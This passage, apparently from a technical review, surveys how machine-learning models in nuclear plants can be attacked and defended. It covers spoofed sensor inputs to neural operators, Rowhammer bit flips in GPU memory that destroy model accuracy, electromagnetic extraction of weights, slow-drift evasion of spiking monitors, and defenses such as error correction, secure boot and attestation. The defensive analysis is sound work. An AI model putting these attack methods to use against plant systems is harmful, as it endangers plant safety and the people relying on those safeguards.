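Roy and colleagues also tested a common check on a model's output, the z-score, which counts how many standard deviations a value lies from its normal average. They flagged any output more than three standard deviations away, but this missed every successful single-input attack. A likely reason is that one false value within the normal range describes a state the plant could be in, so the model predicts an ordinary flow for the wrong conditions, and the check flags only unusual flows.

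The check worked much better on larger attacks. On every model, it flagged at least about 72 percent of the successful attacks with three false inputs and nearly all of those with five or ten. It flagged every successful attack on NOMAD and S-DeepONet with three or more false inputs. Only these attacks caused errors above 40 percent, so an attacker could not cause the largest errors without being flagged. A physical check, such as comparing the fluid speed with the pump's speed, might also catch the single false input. Roy and colleagues recommend such checks but did not test one.

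Keeping the model's internals secret would not have protected it much. Some attacks use gradients, which measure how each input affects the output and normally require access to the model's parameters. Roy and colleagues found that a standard gradient attack outperformed their own search only on NOMAD.

### How much of the error is the model's fault

The scoring makes the models look worse than they are, because it compares the prediction under attack with the model's own clean prediction. Suppose fluid enters at 5.0 meters per second and an attacker changes the reading to 4.25. A perfect model would predict a flow about 15 percent slower and be scored as having an error of about 15 percent, even though its prediction is correct for the altered reading. Roy and colleagues also proved that an accurate neural operator must inherit the sensitivities of the system it imitates. Better training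 therefore cannot remove the part of the measured error that comes from the physical system's own sensitivity.

A false reading would misinform an operator whether the model exaggerates its effect or is right about the physics. Engineers can retrain a model that exaggerates the effect, but if the model is right, they have to protect the reading.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the consequences for a reactor. The fluid entered at temperatures from about −10°C to 50°C, far cooler than in a power reactor, and no controller or operator acted on the predictions. Roy and colleagues assumed that the attacker could already change inputs, an ability that took a major operation to gain at Natanz.

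### Defenses and their cost in accuracy

A month later, part of the same group tested a defense in *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026). They used a simpler problem, Burgers' equation, which describes how a wave in a thick fluid steepens and fades along a line. Their attacker added a smooth bump to the starting wave, covering about 20 of its 64 points, with a height of up to 30 to 60 percent of the wave's usual peak. They compared the model's answer with the true solution for the altered wave, which avoids the scoring problem in the heat exchanger study.

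Ordinary training gave an error of 3.27 percent on clean inputs and 12.15 percent under attack. Training on a fixed mixture of clean and randomly altered waves reduced the error under attack to 4.53 percent but raised the error on clean inputs to 3.97 percent.

The best defense tested did not have this drawback. It repeatedly attacked the model, calculated the true solutions for the cases where the model did worst, and added them to the training data, while reserving a share of each batch for clean waves. The network also compressed its 64 inputs into 32 numbers and expanded them again, which tends to remove details that do not fit a normal wave. Together these steps reduced the error to 1.21 percent on clean waves and 0.83 percent under attack, using the same total of 600 simulations.

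The model did better under attack than without one, which is odd. The attacker could add a bump of zero height, so the worst attack on any test case should be at least as bad as no attack. Either the search missed the worst attacks or the two figures come from different test cases. The study also reports single training runs and used the same kind of attack for training and testing. The result is promising but needs repeating with an attack that the model has not seen.

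Even a perfect score on this test would not protect a plant from sensor spoofing. The defense trains the model to calculate the right flow for whatever reading it receives, so if the reading is false, the model will calculate a flow that matches the false reading instead of the actual flow in the plant.

Another possible defense is to run several different models and compare their answers. Roy and colleagues took successful single-input attacks on one heat exchanger model and tried them on the others. Attacks designed for S-DeepONet worked on the other models only 2 to 6 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent on S-DeepONet itself. The results for the other three models are harder to interpret, because attacks designed for them succeeded only 9 to 13 percent of the time when reapplied to the same model. Attacks designed for NOMAD, one of the three, worked more often on S-DeepONet (36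 percent) than on NOMAD.

### Learned controllers in simulated reactors

False readings matter more when a model's output controls equipment. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021), a study of electricity grids, notes that manufacturers often keep the workings of their controllers secret. It argues that an attacker who cannot alter a learned controller would instead falsify its measurements, with changes small enough to pass the usual checks for bad data. Tests of learned reactor controllers have mostly measured how well they work with accurate data.

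*Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a controller for the control drums of a simulated microreactor. These are cylinders around the core with neutron-absorbing material on one side, and turning them raises or lowers the power. The best version kept the reactor within 10 pcm of criticality, meaning that each generation of neutrons differed in size from the last by no more than about 0.01 percent. It also kept the power nearly even around the core, and each decision took about 0.025 seconds. The study left temperature control and changing power demand to future work. It reports no measures of how the controller handles false readings or failed sensors.

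In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, Lim, Pylorof and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to slower decisions in a simulated 280-megawatt reactor cooled by molten salt. One co-author, Humberto Garcia, helped develop secure embedded intelligence. The learned program chooses a power target between 50 and 100 percent and decides when to maintain the two main pumps. As in runtime assurance, a simpler program, called a reference governor, adjusts any target that would break a limit on temperature or pump flow. Conventional controllers then move the rods, changing power by at most 5 percent of full power per minute.

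The demonstrations of the system covered a year of operation with pump maintenance, a short run with frequent measurements, and a sudden change in the plant's conditions. In the last case, the digital twin recalibrated itself to match the new measurements. None of the three cases involved false readings or failed sensors. Recalibration could even help an attacker, since the twin may also adjust to falsified measurements. If the governor relies on the same twin, it could then apply its limits to a model that no longer matches the real plant.

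*Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model adapted to control reactor power. The model has 360 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. It reads the current and desired power as text and writes six numbers, which set the position, starting time and speed of each of two groups of control rods. A reactor simulator carries out the command and returns the final power.

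More training data made the controller much more reliable. With 1,000 simulated examples, it finished within 5 percent of the desired power in 36.9 percent of 2,000 test runs. The success rate rose to 83.9 percent with 10,000 examples and 97.4 percent with 100,000. A simple rule that moved the rods in proportion to the requested change had a success rate of 40.7 percent, and a version with six settings for different situations had 75.8 percent. Lee and colleagues note that better conventional controllers exist and that they did not compare the model with them.

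Nearly all the failures came when the model moved both groups of rods at once, which worked in only 23 of 75 attempts. Among the sizes of power change requested, the model did worst on those under 10 percent, where it succeeded 86 percent of the time. That is a weak result, because doing nothing would pass the test whenever the requested change was smaller than about 5 percent.

The setup could not test how the controller handles bad data during a maneuver, because the model issues one command per run and receives no readings while the rods move. In one extra experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a version that also received the starting positions of the rods. It finished within 5 percent of the target in 99.6 percent of runs from the usual positions and 90.3 percent from reversed ones. They could have given this version false positions, but did not. They state that their results do not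 show reliability under sensor faults, worn equipment or adversarial inputs.

The model is also large for an industrial controller. At four bytes per parameter, it needs 1.44 GB of memory, almost three times the 512 MB maximum that Dahm and colleagues give for such controllers. At one byte per parameter, it would need 360 MB, leaving little memory for anything else.

### Models small enough for edge hardware

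Some researchers have designed much smaller models, mainly to detect attacks rather than control equipment. In *Securing Radiation Detection Systems with an Efficient TinyML-Based IDS for Edge Devices*, Rivas Pizarro, Zaheer and colleagues (2025) built an intrusion detector for radiation monitors using TinyML, which is machine learning on very small devices. They sorted public radiation measurements into clusters, then altered some of the values and upload times to imitate six kinds of attack, including false data and denial of service.

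Their detector uses XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They shrank it by dropping less useful inputs, limiting the number and depth of the trees, and storing numbers with less precision (quantization). Memory use fell from 275 KB to 7.4 KB, and accuracy fell from 99.835 to 99.806 percent.

The gain in speed is probably much smaller than the paper reports. It says the time per reading fell from 8.8 milliseconds to less than 0.01. But the original detector took less total time than another model listed at 0.0104 milliseconds per reading, so the 8.8 figure is probably a thousand times too high. The time would then have fallen by about a quarter, from 0.0088 to 0.0064 milliseconds. Rivas Pizarro and colleagues measured these times on an ordinary Windows computer with 16 GB of memory, not on an edge device.

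The accuracy figures also warrant caution. The researchers applied their simulated attacks to particular clusters of readings, grouped partly by place and time, so a detector could score well by recognizing where and when a reading came from, without learning what an attack looks like. They also removed many normal readings to balance the data, so the final accuracy is a poor measure of the false alarm rate in a real monitor, where attacks are rare.

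*Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems* (Roy, Talukder and Alam, 2026) tests a different way to reduce computation. Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells, which send a signal only when their input builds up past a threshold. In this design, a sensor reading produces a signal, or spike, only if it has changed by more than half its normal standard deviation since the previous second. About 93 percent of the possible inputs are then zero, and a suitable chip can skip them.

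The data came from a laboratory testbed with a boiler, a turbine and a water-treatment system, connected by a simulation of power generation. The testbed has 79 sensor channels and does not include a reactor. The spiking network has 27,524 parameters, which would take up about 110 KB at four bytes each. It needed 42,433 operations per decision, compared with 535,040 for a conventional network of the same shape. Roy and colleagues estimate from published chip data that the spiking network would use 2.5 times less energy than the conventional one. They ran everything on a graphics processor, where the spiking network was simulated, so nobody has yet measured the saving on a neuromorphic chip.

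The monitor was also meant to learn about new parts of a plant as builders completed them. Simply training it on the turbine and then the water system made it worse at detecting attacks on the boiler, with F1 falling from 1.000 to 0.821. Mixing in stored examples from earlier training and discouraging changes to important parameters largely solved this. The average F1 was 0.979 in the main run and 0.949 across three runs with different random starting points, compared with 0.999 for separate conventional networks. However, storing examples creates a new opportunity for data poisoning, because an attacker could corrupt them.

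In a test of its speed, the monitor detected all 25 attacks, taking 0.6 seconds on average. But the training data included parts of the same recordings, so the test does not show how well it would detect a new attack. The paper also does not report how often the monitor raised false alarms in that test. This matters because an alarm that was always on would also have detected all 25 attacks, with no delay.

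### What compression does to robustness

Neither of these studies attacked the small model to see whether it was easier to deceive than a large one. A small loss of accuracy does not answer that question. Suppose a detector raises an alarm at scores above 0.50, and quantization shifts each score by up to 0.02. If ordinary test cases score near 0 or 1, accuracy will hardly change. But an attacker who can query the detector will look for inputs that score close to 0.50, where a shift of 0.02 can suppress an alarm.

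The neuromorphic monitor provides some indirect evidence. When Roy and colleagues raised the threshold for a spike from 0.1 to 0.75 standard deviations, the share of zero inputs rose from 85 to 95 percent and F1 for the boiler fell from 0.982 to 0.931. They attribute the loss to slow temperature changes that no longer produced spikes. An attacker could exploit this by changing a false reading slowly. At the chosen threshold of 0.5, a reading that rose by 0.1 standard deviations a second would be six standard deviations off after a minute without producing a spike. A monitor that also received the actual value every minute could detect this with little overhead.

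Other kinds of compression might make a model more robust. The defense for Burgers' equation compressed 64 inputs into 32 numbers, and that step alone cut the error under attack from 12.15 to 2.64 percent while slightly improving accuracy on clean data. Dropping whole inputs is riskier, because if a discarded input would have contradicted a false reading, the attacker no longer has to falsify it. The radiation detector went from 13 columns of data to 8.

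Compression also produces a new network, so engineers would have to repeat any attack test or proof on the compressed version, ideally on the chip that will run it.

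## Laboratory experiments on chips: tampering and radiation

A chip stores a model's numbers as small electric charges in memory, which radiation, a defect or an attacker can change. A working chip also gives off faint electromagnetic signals that depend on what it is calculating, so someone close enough can learn about the model. Researchers have measured both effects on commercial hardware, including AI accelerators small enough to install beside a pump.

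### What one flipped bit does

A neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights. Many networks store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction F. The size of the weight is 2^(E−15) × (1 + F/1024). For a weight of 0.5, E is 14 and F is 0. If one of these bits flips, the effect on the weight depends on which bit it is.

| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
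|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to E, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. Most weights in a typical network are smaller than 2, and all of these have a 0 in that position. The next calculation adds the altered weight's contribution to hundreds of ordinary ones, and the altered contribution dominates the sum.

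Whole-number formats are much less fragile. Suppose a chip stores each weight as one of 256 evenly spaced steps between −1 and 1. Flipping the top bit then moves the weight by 128 steps, or 1.0. That is a large error for one weight, but it cannot outweigh the rest of the network. Engineers use quantization to fit a model onto a small chip, and it also limits the harm from a single bit flip.

### Bit flips as an attack

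Rowhammer is a weakness in common memory chips. Accessing one row of memory cells very frequently disturbs the charge in neighboring rows, so a program can change data it has no permission to touch. Researchers had known of the effect on ordinary processors for a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it in the memory of a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models.

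Their target was an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, with its error correction switched off. The attacker could run ordinary programs on the same GPU as the victim, without special privileges. The team found eight bits that it could flip and used four of them against five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. Two of the four lined up with the highest exponent bit of a weight, and flipping either one ruined every model's accuracy. ResNet50 fell from 80.26 percent accuracy to 0.08 percent or less, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two bits were in the fraction part of a weight, and flipping them never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

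The attackers did not have to find a particularly important weight. They made 50 attempts on each model, hitting a different weight each time. With one of the damaging bits, the best of the first eight attempts destroyed more than 99 percent of the accuracy on average. They found no usable flip for models with 32-bit weights, though they expected that a longer search would find some. They found no flips at all on two other NVIDIA GPUs.

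A broken attack detector in a reactor might be harder to notice than an image classifier that is always wrong. If a flipped weight permanently pushes the detector's score toward "normal", its display will look the same as it does when there is no attack, and nobody will discover the fault until the detector misses a real one. A plant can guard against this by regularly feeding the detector a recorded attack and checking that the alarm sounds.

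The access these attackers had is common in cloud data centers, where customers share GPUs. A device in a pump room would normally run only the plant's own software, so an intruder would first need to gain access to it. A shared server on the plant's premises is more exposed, because an attacker could use a flaw in a minor program to damage a more important one.

### Error-correcting memory and its limits

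NVIDIA mainly recommends switching on error correction to defend against these attacks. On the A6000, this slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent and used about 6.5 percent of the memory, according to *GPUHammer*.

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each block of data. A small version protects four data bits, say 1 0 1 1, with three check bits. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even:

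- Check A covers bits 1, 2 and 4, so it is 0.
- Check B covers bits 1, 3 and 4, so it is 1.
- Check C covers bits 2, 3 and 4, so it is 0.

If bit 3 flips, checks B and C fail while A still passes. Bit 3 is the only data bit that belongs to B and C but not to A, so the memory flips it back. If bits 1 and 2 both flip, B and C also fail and A passes, so the memory flips bit 3, which was correct, and leaves three wrong bits instead of two.

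Practical designs add one more check over the whole block. This check fails after one flip but passes after two, so the memory can detect a double error and stop instead of making a bad repair. Three flips also make the check fail, so the memory may treat them as a single error and pass on corrupted data as if it were repaired.

This is strong protection against accidents. Workstation GPUs appear to apply such a code to every 16 bytes. A gigabyte holds 62.5 million such blocks, so a second random flip has about one chance in 62 million of landing in the same block as the first.

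An attacker can produce so many bit flips that two or three are likely to fall in the same block of memory. *GPUHammer* and three attacks that followed it produced between 16 and 758 flips per gigabyte. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation GPU models with error correction off. In the parts of memory they tested, 387 blocks had two flips and another two blocks had three. With error correction on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error in an A6000 about once an hour, and each error stopped the GPU until someone reset it. They also showed that an ordinary user could gain full control of the machine, which would allow an intruder to replace an AI model instead of only damaging it.

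Error correction still helps, because most damage that would otherwise be silent is either repaired or causes a crash. The GPU also counts its repairs. Natural flips are rare, so a plant that monitors the count could treat a sudden jump as good evidence of an attack on the memory.

Error correction protects only against changes made without a proper write command. When an intruder with write access replaces a weight, the memory calculates new check bits to match, and the new weight passes every later check.

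### Reading a model from outside

A chip's electromagnetic signals vary slightly with the numbers it processes. With enough recordings, an attacker can test guesses about a hidden weight and keep the one that best fits the signal. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used this method on two of NVIDIA's small Jetson computers, which manufacturers build into cameras, drones and robots. They recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image model on a Jetson Nano and 316 from the first layer on the newer Orin Nano.

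The attackers had to open the device, hold a probe near the chip, and know the model's structure and inputs. Recording took ten days on the Nano and one day on the Orin. After that, each 16-bit weight took about six minutes of computing, so every million weights would take over 11 years on one machine. The work splits easily among many machines, and Horvath and colleagues judged that recovering a whole model was beyond their own resources but within a state's.

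Small models offer less protection. At the same rate, attacking a network with 27,524 parameters, the size of the neuromorphic plant monitor described earlier, would take one machine less than four months. This estimate is rough because that monitor would run on a different kind of chip. A reactor in steady operation may be harder to attack than the laboratory setup, because the attack relies on varied inputs and the plant's readings hardly change.

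*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices. The attack recovered the structure of several well-known image models, including the type and size of each layer, with 99.91 percent accuracy, but it did not extract the weights. It required physical access and the ability to run the attacker's own models on the device. Horvath and colleagues had to assume that the attacker already knew the model's structure. This attack can recover it, although nobody has yet combined the two attacks on one chip. *Leaking at the Edge* (Pankner, Gnad and colleagues) shows that signals from the same accelerator can also be used to recover a model's inputs. Such a leak is serious for medical images, but probably less so for reactor data such as coolant temperatures.

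A stolen model is most useful to an attacker who cannot freely query the plant's own monitor without raising an alarm. The theft also leaves the original unchanged, so the plant may never find out.

NVIDIA responded to Horvath and colleagues by recommending that users prevent physical access. Shielding and added electrical noise weaken the signal, and performing the multiplications in a random order makes it harder to interpret. Random ordering also slows the chip, which matters if the model has to keep up with a controller. For most plants, a locked steel cabinet with a tamper switch is likely to be the best value, because an attacker would have to record for ten days without being noticed. That may be easier at an unstaffed site.

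### Upsets from passing particles

Radiation harms chips in two ways that require different defenses. A single particle can knock loose enough charge to flip a bit or corrupt a calculation. This leaves the circuit intact, so rewriting the data or restarting the device removes the error. Accumulated dose damages the chip's material, and a restart does not repair it.

To study single upsets, researchers put chips in a neutron beam. The ChipIR facility in England imitates the neutrons that cosmic rays create in the atmosphere. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a beam intensity of 3.5 million neutrons per square centimeter per second, compared with 13 per hour at sea level. One minute in the beam therefore exposes a chip to as many neutrons as more than 1,800 years at sea level. The experimenters kept errors below one per thousand runs of the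 program, so that two faults would rarely occur in the same run and they could scale the results down to natural conditions.

Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, ran six image-recognition models on Edge TPUs at ChipIR. Their 266 hours of exposure correspond to about 29 million years at sea level. (The paper gives 258 billion years, but its figures work out to 258 billion hours.) Most errors changed the model's confidence by a few percentage points without changing its answer.

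The exceptions came mainly from the first stage of the model, which condenses the image into a short list of numbers. Errors there led to a wrong answer 15 to 20 percent of the time, because everything afterward depends on that list. The stage needs little computing, so Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues suggest running it more than once and comparing the results. They also found that the larger of two similar models was more accurate, at 97 percent compared with 93, but had 5.3 times as many corrupted outputs, so a designer who picks a model by accuracy alone could choose the less reliable one.

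The accelerator rarely crashed, but the small computer controlling it was outside the beam. In a plant, both parts of the device would be exposed to radiation.

More recent work casts doubt on the many studies that flip single bits in software instead of exposing chips to a beam. Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, exposed Edge TPU-type accelerators to neutrons, protons and heavy ions and found that a fault typically corrupted a rectangular block of a layer's output. They built a software tool that reproduces such blocks, and its predicted failure rates were within a factor of 1.7 of the beam results on average. Tonetto, Pimenta and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Misprediction*, likewise argue that studies confined to one level, such as the circuit or the program, miss how a particle strike becomes a wrong prediction.

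Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Single Event Effect on RK3588 Neural Processing Unit*, tested a commercial chip with a built-in AI accelerator at a neutron source in China. They recorded 14,018 errors. About four of these (0.03 percent) halted the accelerator or crashed the system. The rest changed the model's accuracy or speed, in some cases for the better.

The total exposure was 8.25 billion neutrons per square centimeter, roughly what a chip would receive in 72,000 years at sea level. One such chip in an ordinary building would then have an error about every five years and a crash or halt about every 18,000 years. These rates are too low to be much of a concern for a monitoring model.

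### What changes near a reactor

These beams best represent places far from the core, such as a control room or an outdoor cabinet, where most neutrons come from the sky. Closer to the reactor, neutrons also leak through the shielding, and a level that is safe for people can still be too high for an unprotected chip. For example, one neutron per square centimeter per second is about 277 times the sea-level rate. If each neutron were as likely to cause an error as in the Chinese test, a chip exposed to that rate would have an error about once a week. At neutron energies near 1 million electronvolts (MeV), a person working there 2,000 hours a year would receive about 0.27 rem, well under the US limit of 5 rem for radiation workers.

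The estimate could be too high or too low. Fission neutrons start with about 2 MeV on average, while cosmic-ray neutrons can have hundreds of MeV, so many reactor neutrons would have less effect. But very slow neutrons can cause upsets in chips that contain the isotope boron-10. Gabrisch, Steffens and colleagues (2024) tested an Edge TPU with 14 MeV neutrons, which is closer to reactor conditions but still too energetic. Measurements beside an operating reactor, with the actual chip and shielding, would be more reliable than any scaled estimate.

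Accumulated dose sets a firmer limit on where a chip can go. Gamma rays and charged particles trap charge in a chip's insulating layers until transistors leak current or switch at the wrong voltage. Engineers measure the dose in rad (1 rad is 0.01 joules absorbed per kilogram). Google exposed one of its data-center TPUs and its memory to a proton beam to test whether such chips could work in orbit. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports that the memory began to behave irregularly at about 2,000 rad and that the chip had no permanent failure from dose at 15,000 rad.

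A room where someone could work full time without exceeding 5 rem a year has a gamma dose rate of at most about 0.0025 rad per hour. A chip running there continuously for 40 years would absorb less than 900 rad, so this kind of TPU would probably become obsolete before radiation made it fail. Near the pipes that carry coolant from the core, the rate can be well above 1 rad per hour. Even at 1 rad per hour, the memory would absorb 2,000 rad in 12 weeks, and the chip would pass 15,000 rad in less than two years. Designers can place the sensor alone in such an area and run a cable to a computer behind the shielding.

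The two kinds of damage are easy to confuse in an experiment. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) reports an example. The experimenters first used a narrow beam on the processor, then a wide beam that also reached other parts of the board. Problems appeared with the wide beam, but the board had already absorbed dose from the earlier runs, including five that nobody monitored, so the experimenters could not conclude that the memory chip newly exposed by the wide beam was the cause. They tested only one board, with one small network and ten images, and they warn against applying the error rates to anything else.

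Engineers still lack a good way to compare the radiation tolerance of AI chips that differ so much, so buyers cannot yet look up a chip's radiation rating as easily as its speed. For this reason, NASA, which has tested the SAKURA-II edge accelerator, describes its method as a start toward a baseline test.

Several reactor designers want to use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), a type of configurable chip, in protection systems. Most FPGAs store their circuit layout in memory, so a flipped bit can change the circuit until the device reloads the layout. Some use flash memory, which is much harder to upset. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes a neutron test of a spiking network on a flash-based FPGA and notes that the results of earlier tests of neuromorphic processors ranged from a slight loss of accuracy to complete failure.

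### Limiting values and checking weights

Error-correcting memory does not correct faults in arithmetic, and some accelerators lack such memory. According to Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, the Edge TPU's input buffers have no error protection.

Limiting the values inside the network is a remedy that takes little computation. Suppose an artificial neuron never produced more than 10 during training. An input of 2 times a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to its output. If the highest exponent bit of the weight flips, the contribution becomes 65,536. Capping the output at 10 reduces the error from 65,535 to 9, and the network then has a good chance of still giving the right answer. The limit has no effect on errors that leave the output below 10, which include most flips in an 8-bit model and any change that an attacker has designed to look normal.

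The device can also check the stored weights directly. Every few minutes, it calculates a checksum, a short number derived from all the weights, and compares it with the correct value. This catches small changes as well as large ones, but the model stays corrupted until the next check. To protect against tampering, the correct value has to be stored where an intruder can't change it, because anyone who can rewrite both the weights and the checksum can make them match.

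### Three copies and a vote

Triple redundancy runs three copies of a unit and takes the majority answer. If each copy works with probability r and the copies fail independently, all three work with probability r³ and exactly two work with probability 3r²(1 − r). Together these give 3r² − 2r³. With r = 0.99, the result is 0.9997, so the chance of failure falls from 1 percent to 0.03 percent. (This assumes that the voter never fails, so engineers keep it very simple.)

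The result of this calculation depends largely on the assumption that the three units fail independently. Suppose they also share a flaw that disables all of them at once with a probability of 0.1 percent. The chance of failure rises from 0.03 to 0.13 percent, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the shared flaw. Adding a fourth or fifth unit would not reduce the risk from that flaw. Even radiation can violate the assumption, since one particle may flip several neighboring cells in an FPGA that holds all three units.

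Voting among three copies of one model does not protect against a false input chosen by an attacker, because the copies contain the same weights and make the same calculation. If a false reading makes the model give a wrong answer nine times in ten, all three copies will give the same wrong answer nine times in ten. Voting also fails if the attacker tampers with the model before the plant installs it. Staff may then take three matching answers as strong evidence that the answer is correct.

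Different models would sometimes disagree, although some attacks built for one model also fooled another in the heat exchanger tests. Separate sensors for each copy would probably help more, because the attacker would have to falsify several readings.

Existing protection systems already use voting between redundant channels. *Field Programmable Gate Array-Based Reactor Protection Systems* (Karch, Gray and Rowland, 2024) examines four FPGA-based designs with NRC-approved reports. In a common arrangement, the reactor trips when any two of four channels signal a trip. An attacker would have to keep three channels from signaling to block a trip but trigger only two to cause one, so the design favors shutdown. If all four channels use the same chip and circuit, though, one hidden flaw could keep them all from signaling.

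### Starting from code the device can trust

To stop someone from installing a false model, a device needs a root of trust, a protected component that holds keys and vouches for the software the device loads. Secure boot uses it in a chain:

1. When the device starts, it runs a short program from memory that nobody can rewrite. This program contains the manufacturer's public key.
2. It checks the digital signature on the next program. Only the holder of the matching private key could have made a valid one.
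3. That program checks the operating system, which checks the control software and the file of weights.
4. If any signature is wrong, the device refuses to continue and falls back on a known good copy or a simple backup controller.

The chain covers only what the device loads at startup. If a bit flips later, or an intruder changes the weights in working memory, the change would go unnoticed until the next restart, and a controller may run for years without restarting.

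Attestation lets a remote control center check what a device is running. The center sends the device a random number. The device calculates a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of its current software and weights, and its root of trust signs the hash together with the random number. The center checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. An intruder cannot replay an old answer, because it would contain the wrong random number. Attestation could confirm that a chip still holds the network for which engineers proved a safety property, as long as the intruder cannot tamper with the part that calculates the hash.

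### Sandia's secure element for reactor controls

This scheme is harder to apply to FPGAs because they have no operating system or ordinary startup sequence where a designer could insert the checks. The four protection systems in Sandia's study also rely largely on simple checksums to protect their data. These catch accidental errors, but an attacker who changes a message can calculate a new checksum to match.

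Karch and colleagues built a laboratory prototype from an FPGA and a secure element, a tamper-resistant chip like the one in a bank card. The secure element signs the data that enter and leave the protection system, so a remote center can verify where they came from. Many other security methods need two-way communication, but a signature needs no reply, so it can pass through a data diode. The signature also stays attached to the data as they move through less protected networks and into the archive, where it could help investigators who suspect an intruder altered the records.

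The prototype took 76 milliseconds on average, and at most 95, to hash and sign a message. An older smart card with a different signature method took 2.4 seconds. The aim was one signature every five seconds, so the prototype was easily fast enough for remote monitoring, but it would be too slow to sign each reading in a control loop that runs a thousand times a second. Ordinary encryption with a shared key can keep up with such a loop, according to slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2024), and researchers have tried encrypted control on test rigs. However, anyone who can check a message with a shared key can also forge one.

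The prototype sits beside the protection system and does not affect its decisions. Karch and colleagues first planned to monitor communications inside the FPGA system, but they dropped that plan for two reasons. An NRC-endorsed standard advises against building cybersecurity features into safety systems, where they could add new ways to fail, and any change to an approved design could require expensive relicensing. This is a sensible compromise, but it means the secure element can only report tampering, not prevent it.

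It also leaves the FPGA's own configuration file unprotected. Karch and colleagues gave this lower priority because changing the file would probably require physical access to a well-guarded area. But they designed the prototype for advanced reactors, which they expect to have less physical security than existing plants, so the file may deserve more attention in those reactors. They did not consider heat, earthquakes or other plant conditions in their tests.

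Low demand may be as much of an obstacle as technology. Sandia National Laboratories observes that reactor vendors who rely on physical isolation may see little value in protecting messages.

### TAIGA, a guard in hardware

Secure boot and attestation verify a program's identity but not the safety of its commands. In the mid-2010s, researchers at Virginia Tech developed TAIGA (Trustworthy Autonomic Interface Guardian Architecture) to guard a controller's commands even after malware takes over its software. It uses a chip that combines an ordinary processor with configurable circuits. The control program runs on the processor, but every reading and command passes through the circuits, which the program cannot see or alter.

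The circuits contain the limits of the physical process, a simple backup controller and the logic to switch to it. A copy of the control program can also run faster than real time, connected to a model of the plant. If this simulation predicts that the controller will break a limit, the backup can take over early enough to keep the process stable.

TAIGA is a form of runtime assurance in which the monitor sits outside the software it guards. It would suit a learned controller because it can check a command without tracing how the model produced it. Like other monitors, it depends on accurate sensor readings, so it would stop malware in the controller but not an attacker who had altered the sensor. The preview would also be harder to build for a large neural network, because a second copy would have to run several times faster than the first on a chip that may barely be able to run one.

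### Replacing cryptography in a device that lasts decades

A reactor may run for 40 years or more, and few signature schemes have stayed trustworthy that long. Sandia's prototype uses P-256 elliptic-curve signatures, which a large enough quantum computer could break. An attacker who could forge the manufacturer's signatures could sign a tampered model, and secure boot would accept it.

Some keys have to stay secure longer than others. A control center checks the signature on a temperature reading within seconds, so a forgery method discovered in 2050 would not affect decisions made in 2030. But the key a device trusts when it starts has to stay secure for as long as the device is in service.

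Replacements are on sale. Electronic Design's *Secure Control FPGA Packs Post-Quantum Protections* (2025) reports that Lattice Semiconductor has introduced small FPGAs that support all of CNSA 2.0, the US set of algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. One of these algorithms, the signature scheme ML-DSA, relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

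The new schemes may need replacing too. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers that the US standards agency was still considering. Their attack broke the weakest version in about an hour on an ordinary computer. SIKE relied on different mathematics from ML-DSA, so the attack does not work on ML-DSA, but experts had studied SIKE for about five years without finding the flaw. A designer who permanently builds one scheme into a reactor's electronics is therefore relying on it to remain unbroken for several decades.

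A safer design lets the plant change schemes, and the details matter:

- The startup program can require two signatures from unrelated schemes, so that a forger has to break both. One could be a hash-based signature, which depends on neither elliptic curves nor lattices. These signatures are large, but a device that receives new software twice a year can afford them.
- The plant has to install a new key while at least one old scheme is still sound. Once an attacker can forge every signature that the device accepts, a remote update from the manufacturer looks the same as one from the attacker, and someone has to visit the site with new hardware.
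- After the change, the device must permanently refuse the old scheme. Otherwise an attacker can simply keep using it.

A separate secure element makes this easier, since technicians could swap it without altering the protection system, though they would have to recheck the timing. A P-256 signature is 64 bytes long, while the smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes. Over the two-wire link in Sandia's prototype, at a common speed of 400,000 bits per second, the time to send a signature would rise from about 1.4 to 54 milliseconds. The memory, link and control schedule therefore need spare capacity from the start, and the budget needs room for the regulator's review of each change.

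### Random faults and chosen ones

A beam test estimates how often faults occur and what an average one does, but an attacker looks for the worst one. Suppose that one fault in 10,000 makes a detector stop raising alarms. A beam test that records 1,000 faults would have a 90 percent chance of missing it. This gap in the evidence is tolerable for radiation, because a single chip with one fault every five years would run for 50,000 years on average before this one occurred. The gap matters more for tampering, because an attacker who can choose the fault needs to cause it only once.

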